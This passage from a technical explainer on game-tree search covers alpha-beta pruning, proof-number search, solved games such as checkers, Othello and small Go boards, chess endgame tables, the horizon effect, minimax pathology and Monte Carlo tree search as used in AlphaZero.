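An opponent model, a prediction of how a particular opponent chooses moves, can break the remaining ties without lowering the guarantee. A program could work out which moves hold the draw and then play the one its opponent is most likely to answer badly. In *Potential Applications of Opponent-Model Search*, Iida, Uiterwijk and colleagues model a fallible opponent by its own way of evaluating positions, and they also identify a class of procedures that carry no risk. cosmobobak's second player accepts risk. It would play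 a theoretically losing move if it knew that Stockfish would fail to punish it, so its result depends on being right about Stockfish.

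## How can minimax ignore most of the tree and still be exact?

Four of the leaves in the nine-leaf tree cannot change its value. Alpha-beta pruning lets a program skip such leaves without first working out either player's plan. It adds two numbers, alpha and beta, to the minimax function. Alpha is the score MAX can already guarantee by choosing a different move earlier on the path to the current position, and beta is the score MIN can already hold MAX to by doing the same. Once alpha reaches beta, the program skips the rest of the branch, because one player has an earlier alternative that is at least as good and never needs to let the game get there.

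```
function value(position, alpha, beta):
    if the game is over:
        return the score for MAX
    if MAX is to move:
        best = -infinity
        for each child of position:
            best = max(best, value(child, alpha, beta))
            alpha = max(alpha, best)
            if alpha >= beta: leave the loop
    else:
        best = +infinity
        for each child of position:
            best = min(best, value(child, alpha, beta))
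            beta = min(beta, best)
            if alpha >= beta: leave the loop
    return best
```

The first call sets alpha to −∞ and beta to +∞, since neither player has secured anything yet. On the nine-leaf tree, the function reads A's leaves, 3, 5 and 4, and returns 3, so alpha at the root becomes 3. It then reads the first leaf under B, which is 2. MIN can now hold MAX to 2 there, and MAX can already get 3 from A, so the function skips the two 9s. Under C it reads the 1 and skips the rest, having read five of the nine leaves in total.

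The skipped leaves could hold any scores without changing the result. If one of B's skipped leaves scored lower than 2, B would be even worse for MAX, and if it scored higher, MIN would not choose it.

Pruning on MIN's behalf requires a third ply. Suppose again that MIN's second reply to A leads to another choice for MAX, between 5 points and 3 points. MIN's first reply to A has already set beta to 3. The function reads the 5 first. MAX can therefore get at least 5 there, so MIN will avoid that reply and the function skips the other option.

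Several people found the method independently. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, recommended it to the IBM chess programmer Alex Bernstein at the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 but did not convince him. Alexander Brudno published it in the Soviet Union in 1963.

### Why the value stays the same

The function does not always return a position's true value. Let *V* be the value of a position and *g* the number the function returns for it, given bounds alpha and beta with alpha below beta. Three statements, which Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, calls the usual alpha-beta invariant, describe what *g* means:

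- If *g* lies strictly between alpha and beta, *V* equals *g*.
- If *g* is beta or more, *V* is at least *g*.
- If *g* is alpha or less, *V* is at most *g*.

When the game is over, *g* is the score, so all three hold. Otherwise, assume that they hold for every child and that MAX is to move.

1. If some child returns *g* at or above beta, that child is worth at least *g*. MAX could move there, so the position is worth at least *g* too. The function stops and returns *g*, which agrees with the second statement.
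2. If every child returns less than beta, no child is worth more than the number it returned. *V* is therefore at most the highest of those numbers, which is *g*. If *g* is alpha or less, this is the third statement.
3. If *g* is above alpha, take the first child that returned it. Alpha was still below *g* when the function reached that child, so *g* was the child's exact value. *V* is then at least *g* as well as at most *g*.

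The same argument, with high and low swapped, applies to MIN's positions. At the root the bounds are infinite, so every score lies between them and the function returns the exact value.

Choosing the move takes slightly more care than finding the value. Suppose B's leaves were 3, 0 and 9. The function would read the 3, stop, and return 3 for B, although B is worth 0. A program that chose at random between moves with equal results might play B. Keeping the first move that reached the highest result avoids this.

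The proof holds wherever the leaf scores come from. If a program stops early and uses estimates, alpha-beta returns the same value that plain minimax would return from those estimates, including any errors. The proof does require a single score that measures the outcome for both players, so pruning is weaker in games with three or more players.

### The best case

However good its pruning, a program must still examine both players' plans. Take a tree in which every position has *b* moves, every line lasts *d* plies and MAX moves first. MAX's plan branches only at MIN's ⌊*d*/2⌋ turns (*d*/2 rounded down), so it has *b*^⌊*d*/2⌋ leaves. MIN's plan has *b*^⌈*d*/2⌉, with *d*/2 rounded up. The plans share one leaf, so together they contain

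*b*^⌈*d*/2⌉ + *b*^⌊*d*/2⌋ − 1 leaves.

Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore published this analysis in 1975. Alpha-beta examines exactly this many leaves if it always tries the best move first. For the nine-leaf tree the formula gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. With 35 moves per position and eight plies it gives 3,001,249, while plain minimax examines about 2.25 trillion. Plain minimax examines about 1.5 million leaves in a four-ply search, so perfect ordering roughly doubles the depth a program can reach in a given time.

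### Why move order matters

In the worst move order, alpha-beta prunes nothing. If the program examines C, then B, then A, and reaches MIN's strongest reply last each time, it evaluates all nine leaves. With moves in random order, the number of leaves examined is commonly approximated as *b*^(3*d*/4), or about 1.8 billion in the eight-ply example.

The amount of searching depends on move order because one strong reply is enough to reject a bad move. A program that tries that reply first examines one child instead of the 35 it would examine if it tried the reply last. Programs don't know the strongest reply before searching, so they guess which to try first. Captures are a good first guess in chess, and so is a reply that has just refuted a neighbouring move.

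The most effective guesses about the best move come from shallower searches. In iterative deepening, a program searches one ply deep, then two, then three, until its time runs out. It records the best move it found for each position in a transposition table, which stores positions already examined, and tries that move first in the next round. The table also saves work when different move orders lead to the same position. Plaat reports that in strong programs the first move tried is the best one at more than 90% of positions.

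In plain minimax, the shallower searches add about 3% to the work in this example, so Plaat is right to call the extra work negligible. With perfect ordering, however, the seven shallower searches would read about 1.7 million leaves, more than half as many as the eight-ply search itself. They are still worth doing, because random ordering takes hundreds of times more work. If they order the moves badly, the full search takes longer but still gives the correct answer.

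### Proof by search

A plan for MAX that always wins proves that MAX can force a win. The plan needs only one move at each of MAX's turns, but it must cover every reply MIN could make. Similarly, a plan for MIN that always prevents a win proves that MAX can't force one. Proving that a game is a draw takes two plans, one showing that the first player can avoid losing and one showing that the second player can too.

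Some proofs are much smaller than others. A chess move that gives check may leave the opponent two legal replies where a quiet move leaves thirty, so proving even a long win by repeated checks can require few lines. Alpha-beta searches the tree in a fixed order, regardless of proof size. Proof-number search, which Victor Allis and colleagues published in 1994, looks for the smallest proof first.

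*Massively Parallel Proof-Number Search for Impartial Games and Beyond* (Čížek, Balko and Schmid, 2025) describes how proof-number search works. Every position in the tree has a proof number, the least number of unexplored positions that the program would still have to settle to prove a win for MAX. It also has a disproof number, the same count for proving that MAX cannot win. A new position starts with 1 for both. Where MAX moves, the proof number is the lowest of the children's proof numbers, since one winning move is enough, and the disproof number is the sum of the children's disproof numbers. Where MIN moves, the proof number is the sum and the disproof number is the lowest.

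At each step the program walks down from the root, taking the child with the lowest proof number where MAX moves and the child with the lowest disproof number where MIN moves. It adds the moves available at the position it reaches and updates the numbers on the way back up.

Suppose MAX has two moves, one that allows 20 replies and one that allows 2. Their proof numbers are 20 and 2, so the program works on the second move. It finds an immediate win against one of the two replies, which lowers the move's proof number to 1. Against the other reply, MAX's only move leaves MIN 30 answers, so the number rises to 30. The program then turns to the first move, which now looks easier to prove.

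The basic method must store the whole tree. In 2002 Ayumu Nagai introduced a depth-first version that keeps only the current line and the children along it, usually with a transposition table to avoid repeating work. Čížek and colleagues spread the search over 1,024 processor cores and ran it 333 times faster than on one. They applied it to Sprouts, a pencil-and-paper game in which players join spots with lines and a player who cannot move loses. According to a 1991 conjecture, the first player wins exactly when the number of spots divided by 6 leaves a remainder of 3, 4 or 5. The program confirmed this for 42 new starting positions.

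### What counts as solving a game

| Level | What is known | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra-weakly solved | The value of the starting position | Hex |
| Weakly solved | Also a strategy that guarantees that value against any replies | Checkers |
| Strongly solved | The value and a best move for every position that legal play can reach | Connect Four |

In Hex, two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, and one of them must succeed. An extra stone never hurts its owner. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy, so both players would win, which is impossible. The first player therefore has a winning strategy, but the argument does not show what it is.

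Takizawa points out that a strategy guaranteeing a draw counts as a weak solution even if it misses a win after the opponent blunders. Pruning skips the information needed to exploit such blunders. In the nine-leaf tree, alpha-beta establishes that B is worth at most 2 without examining what MAX would gain if MIN answered B badly.

*Semi-Strongly Solved* proposes a level between weak and strong solutions. Such a solution gives the exact value of every position that can arise when either player always follows a fixed best move and the other plays anything. With ideal move ordering, the search takes at most about *d* times as much work as alpha-beta. For Connect Four, a strong solution covers 9,074 times as many positions as a semi-strong one. Takizawa also built a semi-strong solution for 6×6 Othello.

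A small enough game does not need a stored solution, because a program can compute perfect moves on demand. *Collapsi is strongly solved* (2025) describes an alpha-beta program that searches any position of the game Collapsi to the end in about 0.4 milliseconds.

### Checkers and Othello

In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues weakly solved checkers, the 8×8 form of draughts, showing that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and the project took 18 years. The team worked backwards from the end of the game to build tables of positions with few pieces, and used proof-number search to connect the opening to those tables.

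Othello has about 10²⁸ positions. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, announced that it too is a draw. The calculation used Edax, an alpha-beta program by Richard Delorme, and combined guessing with checking:

1. Takizawa listed the 2,958,551 different positions that can arise after ten moves and had Edax estimate each one.
2. From these he chose 2,587 whose predicted results, if correct, would make the starting position a draw.
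3. He looked 14 moves further, to positions with 36 empty squares, and used more predictions to pick out the ones that mattered. Edax searched these to the end of the game.
4. Where an exact result contradicted a prediction, he recorded it and worked out which other positions the proof now needed. He stopped when none were left.

In all, Edax examined 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions to solve about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares. The predictions affected only which positions it had to solve.

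The main technical doubt was about a change that Takizawa had made to Edax. In *Othello is solved (weakly)* (2023), a TalkChess forum thread started by a user called ernest, John Kominek asked whether the modified program still used shortcuts that can overlook a move. According to the paper, Takizawa had disabled aspiration search, which starts with alpha and beta close together around an expected result. Delorme replied that aspiration search is not a risky shortcut, since narrow bounds still give a valid answer, and that Edax already turns off its risky shortcuts when it solves a position. He then read the modified code and approved it. The change widened the bounds only in the shallow searches that guess the best move, and left the final search unchanged.

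Nobody in that discussion repeated the calculation. Computational Complexity's *Othello. Solved* (2023), a blog post, and Yamana (2024), in *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか*, a Japanese explainer, both cautioned that no one else had checked the result. Takizawa had already addressed hardware faults, noting that most of the machines had error-correcting memory and that anyone can recompute a suspect position with the published software. These safeguards work well against random faults but not against a bug in Edax, which would recur in every rerun. The main evidence against such a bug is Delorme's own testing of the endgame solver on thousands of positions. The result has held up so far, and Čížek and colleagues list Othello among the solved games.

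### Small Go boards

Go is normally played on a 19×19 board, but exact results exist only for very small boards. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, October 2026) added 23 boards to those solved under a rule that forbids recreating any earlier position of the whole board. Eleven of the 23 had not been solved under any rules. Kharma and Schintke measure a board's value by Black's winning margin and establish each margin with two proofs. To show that Black wins by exactly 4, for example, they prove that Black wins if White receives 3.5 bonus points and that White wins if given 4.5.

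The rule makes a transposition table unsafe. A move may be legal when a position is reached by one route and illegal by another, so a stored win may no longer be a win. A proof gives one move for the winner at each turn, so it can fail if the new history forbids that move. It already covers every move by the loser, so it still holds if the loser has fewer options. Kharma and Schintke's program therefore reuses a proof when the new history contains none of the boards that the winner has to create, the loser gains no new moves, and the winner's territory is still safe. On the 3×7 board, this cut the search from 664 billion steps to 112 million.

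The program, which uses depth-first proof-number search, solved 5×5 in 16 minutes on six processor threads. An earlier program needed 5.25 hours with six processes on a slower computer. Black wins all 25 points on 5×5, wins by 4 on 5×6, and wins by 12 on 4×7. Under the simpler repetition rule used in earlier work, Black captures the whole 4×7 board and wins by 28. A solution therefore holds only for the exact rules the program used, including how they treat passes.

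Kharma and Schintke published the code and the command for every run, but their program does not produce proofs that a separate program could check. They estimate that 6×6 would take at least 10¹⁴ steps, about 50 days on one of their machines, and consider it infeasible without a substantially better method.

### Chess

Chess has a strong solution only for the end of the game. Endgame tables give the result of every position with up to seven pieces, kings included, except those where castling is still possible. Programs build the tables backwards from checkmate, using the same maxima and minima as a search.

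Lichess' *Op1* extends the seven-piece tables to some positions with eight pieces. Marc Bourzutschky and Niklas Fiekas, who worked on the tables, chose positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote until there is a capture, which leads to a seven-piece position that the older tables already cover. They could therefore solve these endings without first solving the much larger number that lack such a pair. The new tables hold about 5 × 10¹⁴ positions in 63 tebibytes, which is only 1.3% of all legal eight-piece positions but about half of the eight-piece endings that players actually reach. One entry comes from the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov, where analysts took about thirty years to establish that a single bishop move on move 66 would have drawn. Lichess says full eight-piece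 tables "are not on the horizon".

Pruning does not make it feasible to solve chess from the 32-piece opening position, because even perfectly ordered alpha-beta would have to read a complete plan for each side, with about 10⁵⁹ lines in each. A transposition table would reduce this enormously, and Othello gives a rough idea of how much. The search that solved Othello examined about 15,000 times the square root of the number of positions in the game. The same ratio applied to Shannon's estimate of 10⁴³ chess positions gives about 5 × 10²⁵, or some 30 million times the work for Othello. This extrapolation is crude because games differ in how well programs can guess the best move. Takizawa named chess as a possible next game to be weakly solved, but thought it might need a theoretical breakthrough as well as faster computers.

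## What happens when the search stops before the game ends?

A chess program cannot search to the end of the game, so it uses depth-limited search. The only change to the minimax function is that it counts down the plies left to search and, if the count reaches zero before the game is over, returns the evaluation function's estimate of the position.

From there on the function treats estimates and real scores alike, so MAX's guarantee is only as reliable as the estimates. Kaindl's *Minimaxing*, a 1988 article on why the method works in practice, adds that a single number does not show how reliable it is.

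### The horizon effect

A program with a fixed depth limit may give away material to push a bigger loss past the point where the search stops. In the position below, White has a king on h2 and pawns on f5 and h5. Black has a king on g7 and a pawn on a2, one step from becoming a queen, and White cannot stop it. The program plays White, searches two plies and counts material, with a queen worth 9 and a pawn worth 1.

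```
8  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
7  .  .  .  .  .  .  k  .
6  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
5  .  .  .  .  .  P  .  P
4  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
3  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
2  p  .  .  .  .  .  .  K
1  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
   a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
```

| White's move | Black's strongest reply within two plies | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Any king move | The a-pawn becomes a queen | −7 |
| Pawn to f6, check | The king takes the pawn | 0 |
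| Pawn to h6, check | The king takes the pawn | 0 |

If White gives up a pawn to check Black, Black must answer the check and cannot promote on that turn. The search stops there and scores the position as level, so the program, playing White, gives up the pawn. Black can still promote on its next turn, and White has lost a pawn.

A four-ply search reaches the promotion in every line. It scores the pawn moves at −8 and the best king move at −7, so the program keeps both pawns. A longer series of delaying moves would defeat a four-ply search in the same way. The computer scientist Hans Berliner named this failure the horizon effect.

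A search can also stop halfway through an exchange of pieces. In one of Kaindl's examples, a white rook on h3 can take a black queen on h7, and a one-ply search plays the capture and counts a gain of 9. If Black's king is on g8, it can take the rook back, so the capture is still the right move but gains only 4. If White's queen could take a defended pawn, the same search would count the pawn as a gain and lose the queen.

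The usual remedy is quiescence search, which continues past the depth limit but examines only captures. The player to move can accept the current evaluation or make a capture, after which the opponent has the same choice, until neither side wants to capture. Accepting has to be an option because chess rarely forces a player to capture. When the queen takes the defended pawn, Black can accept a score of +1 for White or recapture and make it −8. Black recaptures, so the program rejects the queen's capture.

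Quiescence search would not save the pawn in the promotion example. After Black's king takes it, White is to move and has nothing to capture, so the search accepts the score of 0. Quiescence search can also misjudge forks. Kaindl describes a white pawn that advances from g2 to g4 and attacks two rooks at once. Whether it wins one may depend on whether a rook can escape with check, which a search limited to captures does not examine.

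### How deeper search can make decisions worse

In some games, which Dana Nau called pathological, searching deeper increases the effect of errors in the evaluation function. Nau and Don Beal showed this independently around 1980. Until then, nearly everyone had assumed that searching deeper would reduce the effect.

Luštrek (2004), in *Minimax Pathology and Real-Number Minimax Model*, sets out the argument for games that end only in a win or a loss. Suppose every position has two moves and is either a win or a loss for the player to move. A position is a loss if both moves lead to wins for the opponent, and otherwise it is a win. If each child is independently a win with probability 0.618, the parent is a loss with probability 0.618² = 0.382 and a win with probability 0.618, so the proportion of wins is the same at every level of the tree. With any other starting proportion, the levels far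 above the leaves would alternate between nearly all wins and nearly all losses, leaving the players few real choices.

Suppose the evaluation function scores a lost leaf as a win with probability *p* and a won leaf as a loss with probability *q*. One ply higher, these error rates change as follows.

- In a position that is a loss, both children are wins for the opponent. Misjudging either one is enough to make the position look like a win, so the new *p* is 1 − (1 − *q*)², or about 2*q*.
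- In a position that is a win, one child is a loss for the opponent 76.4% of the time, and both are 23.6% of the time. The position looks like a loss only if the search misjudges every such child, so the new *q* is about 0.764*p*.

Over two plies, each rate grows by a factor of 2 × 0.764 = 1.528, an average of 1.236 per ply. If both rates start at 1%, this factor alone would raise them to 8.3% after ten plies. The full equations, which include the rarer cases where errors cancel, give about 7.5%. A program that evaluated the same position directly would be wrong 1% of the time, because the argument assumes that the function is equally accurate at every depth. Luštrek notes that the chance of choosing the wrong move approaches 50% as the search gets deeper.

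Judea Pearl invented a board-splitting game that meets the independence condition. Each square of a board holds a random +1 or −1. One player cuts the board vertically into *b* equal strips and keeps one, the other does the same with horizontal cuts, and they alternate until one square is left, which decides the winner. Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, generated 3,200 games for each setting and tested whether a search could tell a winning move from a losing one. The evaluation function was the share of squares favourable to the player who had just moved. With five choices per move and seven plies left, a one-ply search chose correctly 59.4% of the time and a five-ply search 53.8%. With two choices per move, deeper search still helped in games this short.

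Nau also proved a more general result. It applies when the evaluation function can give any position its highest value, largely independently of the values it gives neighbouring positions, and the branching factor is large enough. Searching deeper then makes it increasingly likely that all the moves receive that highest value, so the program has to choose at random.

### Why chess does not behave this way

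Chess programs clearly play better when they search deeper. Kaindl reports an experiment from 1982 in which Ken Thompson played versions of Belle against each other with search limits of three to eight plies. Each extra ply added about 250 Elo points, and the eight-ply version beat the seven-ply version by 16½ to 3½. At least one assumption in the pathology argument must therefore fail for chess, and researchers have disagreed about which.

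Nau's own explanation is that neighbouring chess positions have similar values. He tested this with a second board-splitting game that has the same moves but fills the board differently. Each branch of the game tree gets a random +1 or −1, and a final square is favourable if the branches leading to it add up to more than zero. Positions that share most of their history therefore tend to be similarly strong. In the same test as before, with five choices and seven plies left, accuracy rose from 96.9% with one-ply search to 99.8% with five-ply search.

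Pearl doubted that real games have enough of this similarity, because a stupid enough move can ruin almost any chess position. Kaindl replied that a full search mostly tries stupid moves, so most of the positions where it stops are too one-sided for one more blunder to change who is winning. Some measurements support Kaindl. Beal examined every position with a king and pawn against a king, and found that wins and losses cluster enough for search to help. Luštrek compared the evaluations of 450,000 positions from the chess program Crafty's search with those of the positions one move later, and found that the changes formed a rough bell curve around zero.

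Pearl's alternative explanation was that real games contain early endings, which he called traps. He calculated that if values are independent, the evaluation function's error must fall by more than half with each ply to avoid pathology. A search that reaches checkmates replaces some estimates with certain results, and deeper searches reach more checkmates. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* tested a version of this idea on board splitting, where no game ends early. Its new evaluation function recognised some forced wins, such as a complete row of favourable squares. This removed the pathology in every setting where the old function had shown it.

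That experiment shows that results known for certain can eliminate pathology, but they seem too rare in chess to be the main reason chess programs avoid it. Kaindl cites figures from the program Merlin, in which usually fewer than 0.1% of the positions in a search ended the game. Kaindl thought traps mattered in a broader sense, because deeper search finds forced gains and losses of material that the evaluation function cannot detect by itself.

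Luštrek, Gams and Bratko (2005), in *Why Minimax Works*, blamed the pathology on the assumption that every position is simply a win or a loss. Chess evaluations take many values. Positions deeper in the tree tend to differ more in value, so more of them are clearly good or clearly bad, and a moderate error rarely makes a clear win look like a loss. The evaluation function therefore distinguishes wins from losses more reliably at greater depth. In their model, this was enough to remove the pathology without any similarity between neighbouring positions. Luštrek (2008), in *Pathology in heuristic search*, found that the pathology returns if there are too few possible values, because repeatedly taking maxima and minima eliminates the extremes until only two values are left.

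Deeper search can help even when the evaluation function contains no information. In 1994 Beal and Martin Smith replaced a chess program's evaluations with random numbers and found that it played better the deeper it searched, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. A plausible reason is that the highest of *n* random numbers between 0 and 1 averages *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 0.67 for two moves and 0.97 for thirty. The search therefore favours positions where MAX has many moves and MIN has few, which tend to be good positions for MAX in chess.

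The explanations are compatible. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) studied several factors together in simulated games. Pathology was strongest when the branching factor was high, neighbouring positions differed greatly and the evaluation function took few values, according to the summary in Nguyen and Ramanujan's *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022). Chess has a high branching factor, which alone would make pathology more likely, but its similar neighbouring positions and finely graded evaluations counteract this. Nau and colleagues also found pathological situations in two chess endgames, in a modified form of the board game kalah and in the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle for one player. Kaindl's claim that pathology does not occur in practice was therefore too strong, although it holds for chess as a whole.

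### Beating minimax at kalah

If maxima and minima can amplify errors, a different way of combining the estimates might do better. The product rule, which Pearl suggested, treats each estimate as the probability that MAX wins and assumes that the outcomes are independent. Suppose two children have estimates of 0.6 and 0.5. If MAX moves at the parent, minimax gives it 0.6, while the product rule gives it 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, the chance that at least one child is a win. If MIN moves, minimax gives 0.5 and the product rule gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

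In experiments from the mid-1980s, Chi and Nau compared the minimax and product rules in kalah, where players collect stones from holes on a board (*Predicting the Performance of Minimax and Product in Game-Tree Searching*, 2013). Each player had three holes with at most six stones in each, and the evaluation function was the difference between the numbers of stones the players had collected. Chi and Nau played each of 1,000 random starting boards twice, so that each rule moved first once, and counted only the pairs in which the same rule won both games. They also tested a version of kalah in which the game continues when a player has no move, and another in which no move earns an extra turn.

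Share of counted pairs that minimax won:

| Search depth | Kalah | Play continues without a move | No extra turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.7% | 58.3% | 31.7% |
| 3 | 65.3% | 84.2% | 41.7% |
| 4 | 38.6% | 54.6% | 41.9% |
| 5 | 52.0% | 79.2% | 42.1% |
| 6 | 41.6% | 63.4% | 33.7% |
| 7 | 42.1% | 70.3% | 39.6% |

The product rule did better at four of the six depths in ordinary kalah and at all six without extra turns, while minimax did better throughout when play continued. Chi and Nau explained the pattern by how often the evaluation function ranks two sibling positions wrongly. They took pairs in which the position with the equal or higher estimate was a loss, and measured how often the other was a win. This happened in 23.0% of cases when play continued, 26.3% in ordinary kalah and 29.5% without extra turns. The product rule did better relative to minimax as this rate rose, but three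 games are too few to establish a general pattern. The results are also evidence against traps as a general explanation, because minimax did worse in the version with early endings than in the version without them.

Chi and Nau stopped a contest once it had at least 100 counted pairs and a significant difference, which makes chance differences more likely to appear significant. The win at depth 2 in ordinary kalah is too large to explain that way, but the results near 42% may not be. The contests also gave both rules the same depth. In a timed game minimax would search deeper, because alpha-beta can skip branches and the product rule needs a value for every child. In 3,200 games of board splitting, a similar rule tested by Nau won only marginally more games than minimax, although it chose the correct move significantly more often in tests of single decisions.

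Wilson, Parker and Nau (2009), in *Error Minimizing Minimax*, kept the maxima and minima and also recorded the probability that each result was wrong. Their program ignores a deeper search wherever a direct estimate of the position is more reliable. In 10,000 board-splitting games with a 10% error rate at the leaves, it was the only one of three methods whose decisions did not get worse with depth. Like the product rule, it has no obvious way to prune the search. It also assumes that errors are independent, whereas a real evaluation function that is wrong about a position will often be wrong about the positions that follow it.

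### How much strength more search buys

Chess engines gain from more search, but each increase adds less than the one before. *Learning to Plan via Supervised Contrastive Learning and Strategic Interpolation* (2025) tested a program that uses a neural network to keep only the three most promising continuations at each step. Over at least 600 games per depth against Stockfish, its rating rose from 2,115 Elo at depth 2 to 2,593 at depth 6, an average of about 120 points per ply. The last ply added the least, probably because the search is narrow.

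*Useful data*, a page of measurements by the Stockfish project, reports matches between Stockfish 17 and the older Stockfish 14, which received up to eight times as much time. In games of ten seconds a side plus a tenth of a second per move, having eight times as much time turned the older engine's deficit of 165 points into a lead of 18. That is a gain of 183 points, or about 61 for each doubling. In games six times as long, the gain was only 118 points, or about 39 per doubling. With a more balanced set of openings, which produced far more draws, it was 64 points.

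Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, rated a program in matches of 100 games against Stockfish 13. The program uses Monte Carlo tree search, which grows its tree one position at a time and averages the estimates below each move instead of taking maxima and minima.

| Searches per move | Rating (Elo) | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
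| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Each rating is uncertain by about 50 points either way. At the two largest budgets, several searches also ran at once, which can make each search less useful. The gains might have shrunk a little less if the searches had run one at a time.

Pathology can also occur when a program averages evaluations. Nguyen and Ramanujan studied Monte Carlo tree search in artificial games where every position is a win or a loss. Whenever the player to move has a winning position, at least one move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with a fixed probability. If that probability is 1, the proportions of wins and losses far below a good move are almost the same as those far below a bad one. The averages for the two moves are then almost equal, even if the program evaluates every position perfectly.

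They prove this only for programs that give a very large weight to exploring moves they have rarely tried. For a search of 1,000 positions, the weight must be at least about 8,500, whereas typical settings are close to 1. In experiments, they found pathology in a range of these games under less extreme conditions. They also used Stockfish to compare the games with chess. In 40% to 50% of the chess positions they sampled, more than nine in ten of the alternatives to a good move would change which side was ahead. Mistakes are therefore as serious in many chess positions as in the artificial games, yet Braun's program grew stronger with every increase in its search budget.

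## How do Monte Carlo search and learned evaluations represent the opponent?

Minimax takes the lowest value on the opponent's turn, whereas Monte Carlo tree search averages the results of the lines it has tried. Plaat, one of a generation of researchers brought up on minimax, says the arrival of Monte Carlo tree search in 2006 upset their worldview. The method deliberately left moves untried, yet it played Go much better than minimax.

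### One search, step by step

The program starts with a tree that contains only the current position and repeats four steps until its time runs out.

1. It walks down from the root, choosing a move at each position by a fixed rule, until it reaches a position outside the tree.
2. It adds that position to the tree.
3. It evaluates the new position. Early programs played random moves to the end of the game and recorded the result, whereas AlphaZero, a 2017 program from Google DeepMind, used a neural network's estimate.
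4. It adds the result to the running average of every move on the path, and adds one to each move's count.

The program then plays the move it has tried most often from the root.

AlphaZero's rule for the first step is called PUCT. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, writes it out. At position *s*, the program takes the move *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* × *P*(*s*, *a*) × √(Σ*N*(*s*, *b*)) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*)).

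- *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the search has taken move *a* from *s*, and Σ*N*(*s*, *b*) is the total over all the moves *b* available there.
- *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through that move, from the point of view of the player to move at *s*.
- *P*(*s*, *a*) is the move's prior, the probability that the network gives it before any search.
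- *c* is a constant that sets how much weight exploration gets.

The first term favours moves that have scored well. The second is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. A move's bonus shrinks each time the search tries it.

Because *Q* takes the point of view of the player to move, the same rule picks good moves for MAX at MAX's positions and good replies for MIN at MIN's. When the search finds a strong reply for MIN, it tries that reply more often, and the average value of MAX's move falls. The search then shifts towards a different move for MAX and looks for a strong reply to it. The tree still contains two opposed optimisers, but their choices improve as the search continues, instead of coming from a check of every option.

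### Averages and minima

Suppose MAX has a move that allows 100 replies, of which 99 are worth +1 to MAX and one, the refutation, is worth −1. The replies average 0.98, but the move's minimax value is −1. A program that kept choosing replies at random would still estimate the move's value at about 0.98 however long it searched.

PUCT does better because it chooses replies for MIN. Suppose every reply has a prior of 0.01, *c* is 1, and untried moves start with a *Q* of 0. The search then tries each reply at most once until it finds the refutation, and then chooses it every time for many thousands of searches. If it finds the refutation last, MAX's average changes as follows.

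| Searches of this position | Average for MAX |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 |
| 198 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −0.80 |
| 10,000 | −0.98 |

In 2006 Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proved that under UCT, an older rule without priors, the averages approach the minimax value as the number of searches grows without limit. The bonus for a neglected reply keeps growing, so the search eventually tries every reply again, but the weaker replies take up a shrinking share of the searches. A rough calculation gives the same result for PUCT if every prior is above zero. After *n* searches, a reply that is worse than the best one by an amount *D* has received about *cP*√*n*/*D* of them, so its share falls towards zero as *n* grows.

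The search can take a long time to approach this limit when the network gives a good reply a very low prior. Many programs initially value an untried move slightly below the position's current average, rather than at 0. If the gap is 0.2, the prior is 0.001 and *c* is 1, the exploration bonus closes it only after about 40,000 searches of that one position, which may be several plies down the tree. Until then, the search evaluates the position as if MIN could not play the reply.

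Averaging also has the advantage that one bad estimate among a thousand has little effect on the result. The minimax value of a tree, by contrast, is the estimate at a single leaf, so one badly overrated position can decide the move.

### Training against a copy

AlphaZero learned only from self-play, in which its opponent was a copy of itself, whereas DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo learned partly from human games. According to Joshi, AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself to overtake Stockfish 8, the reigning computer champion.

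In each training game, the program runs a search before every move. Training then moves the network's priors towards the share of the search that each move received, and its evaluations towards the game's final result. A better network improves the next searches, which provide better training examples.

Two copies that always played their best moves would repeat much the same game, so the program varies its choices in training. It plays each move with a probability proportional to *N*^(1/τ), where *N* is the move's visit count and τ is a setting called the temperature. If three moves have visit counts of 60, 30 and 10, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and a temperature of 0.5 gives about 78%, 20% and 2%.

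In AlphaZero, MIN and MAX share the same priors and evaluation function, so the search mostly explores replies that the program would consider in the opponent's place. Joshi's search-contempt variant removes this symmetry by fixing the opponent's mix of replies early in the search, which weakens MIN.

AlphaZero is no longer a current program. Stockfish, which has won most of the major chess engine tournaments since 2020, uses alpha-beta search with a small neural network as its evaluation function. Its main rival, Leela Chess Zero, is an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design. The strongest open-source Go program, KataGo, improves on AlphaZero's method in many ways.

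### Athénan

Athénan, a program by Quentin Cohen-Solal, learns from self-play as AlphaZero did but searches with unbounded minimax, which Richard Korf and David Chickering described in 1996 and few programs had adopted. At each step the program follows the principal variation of the tree it has built so far, adds all the children of the last position, evaluates them and updates the maxima and minima back to the root. If another line now looks better, the next step extends that one. The method has no depth limit, priors or exploration bonus.

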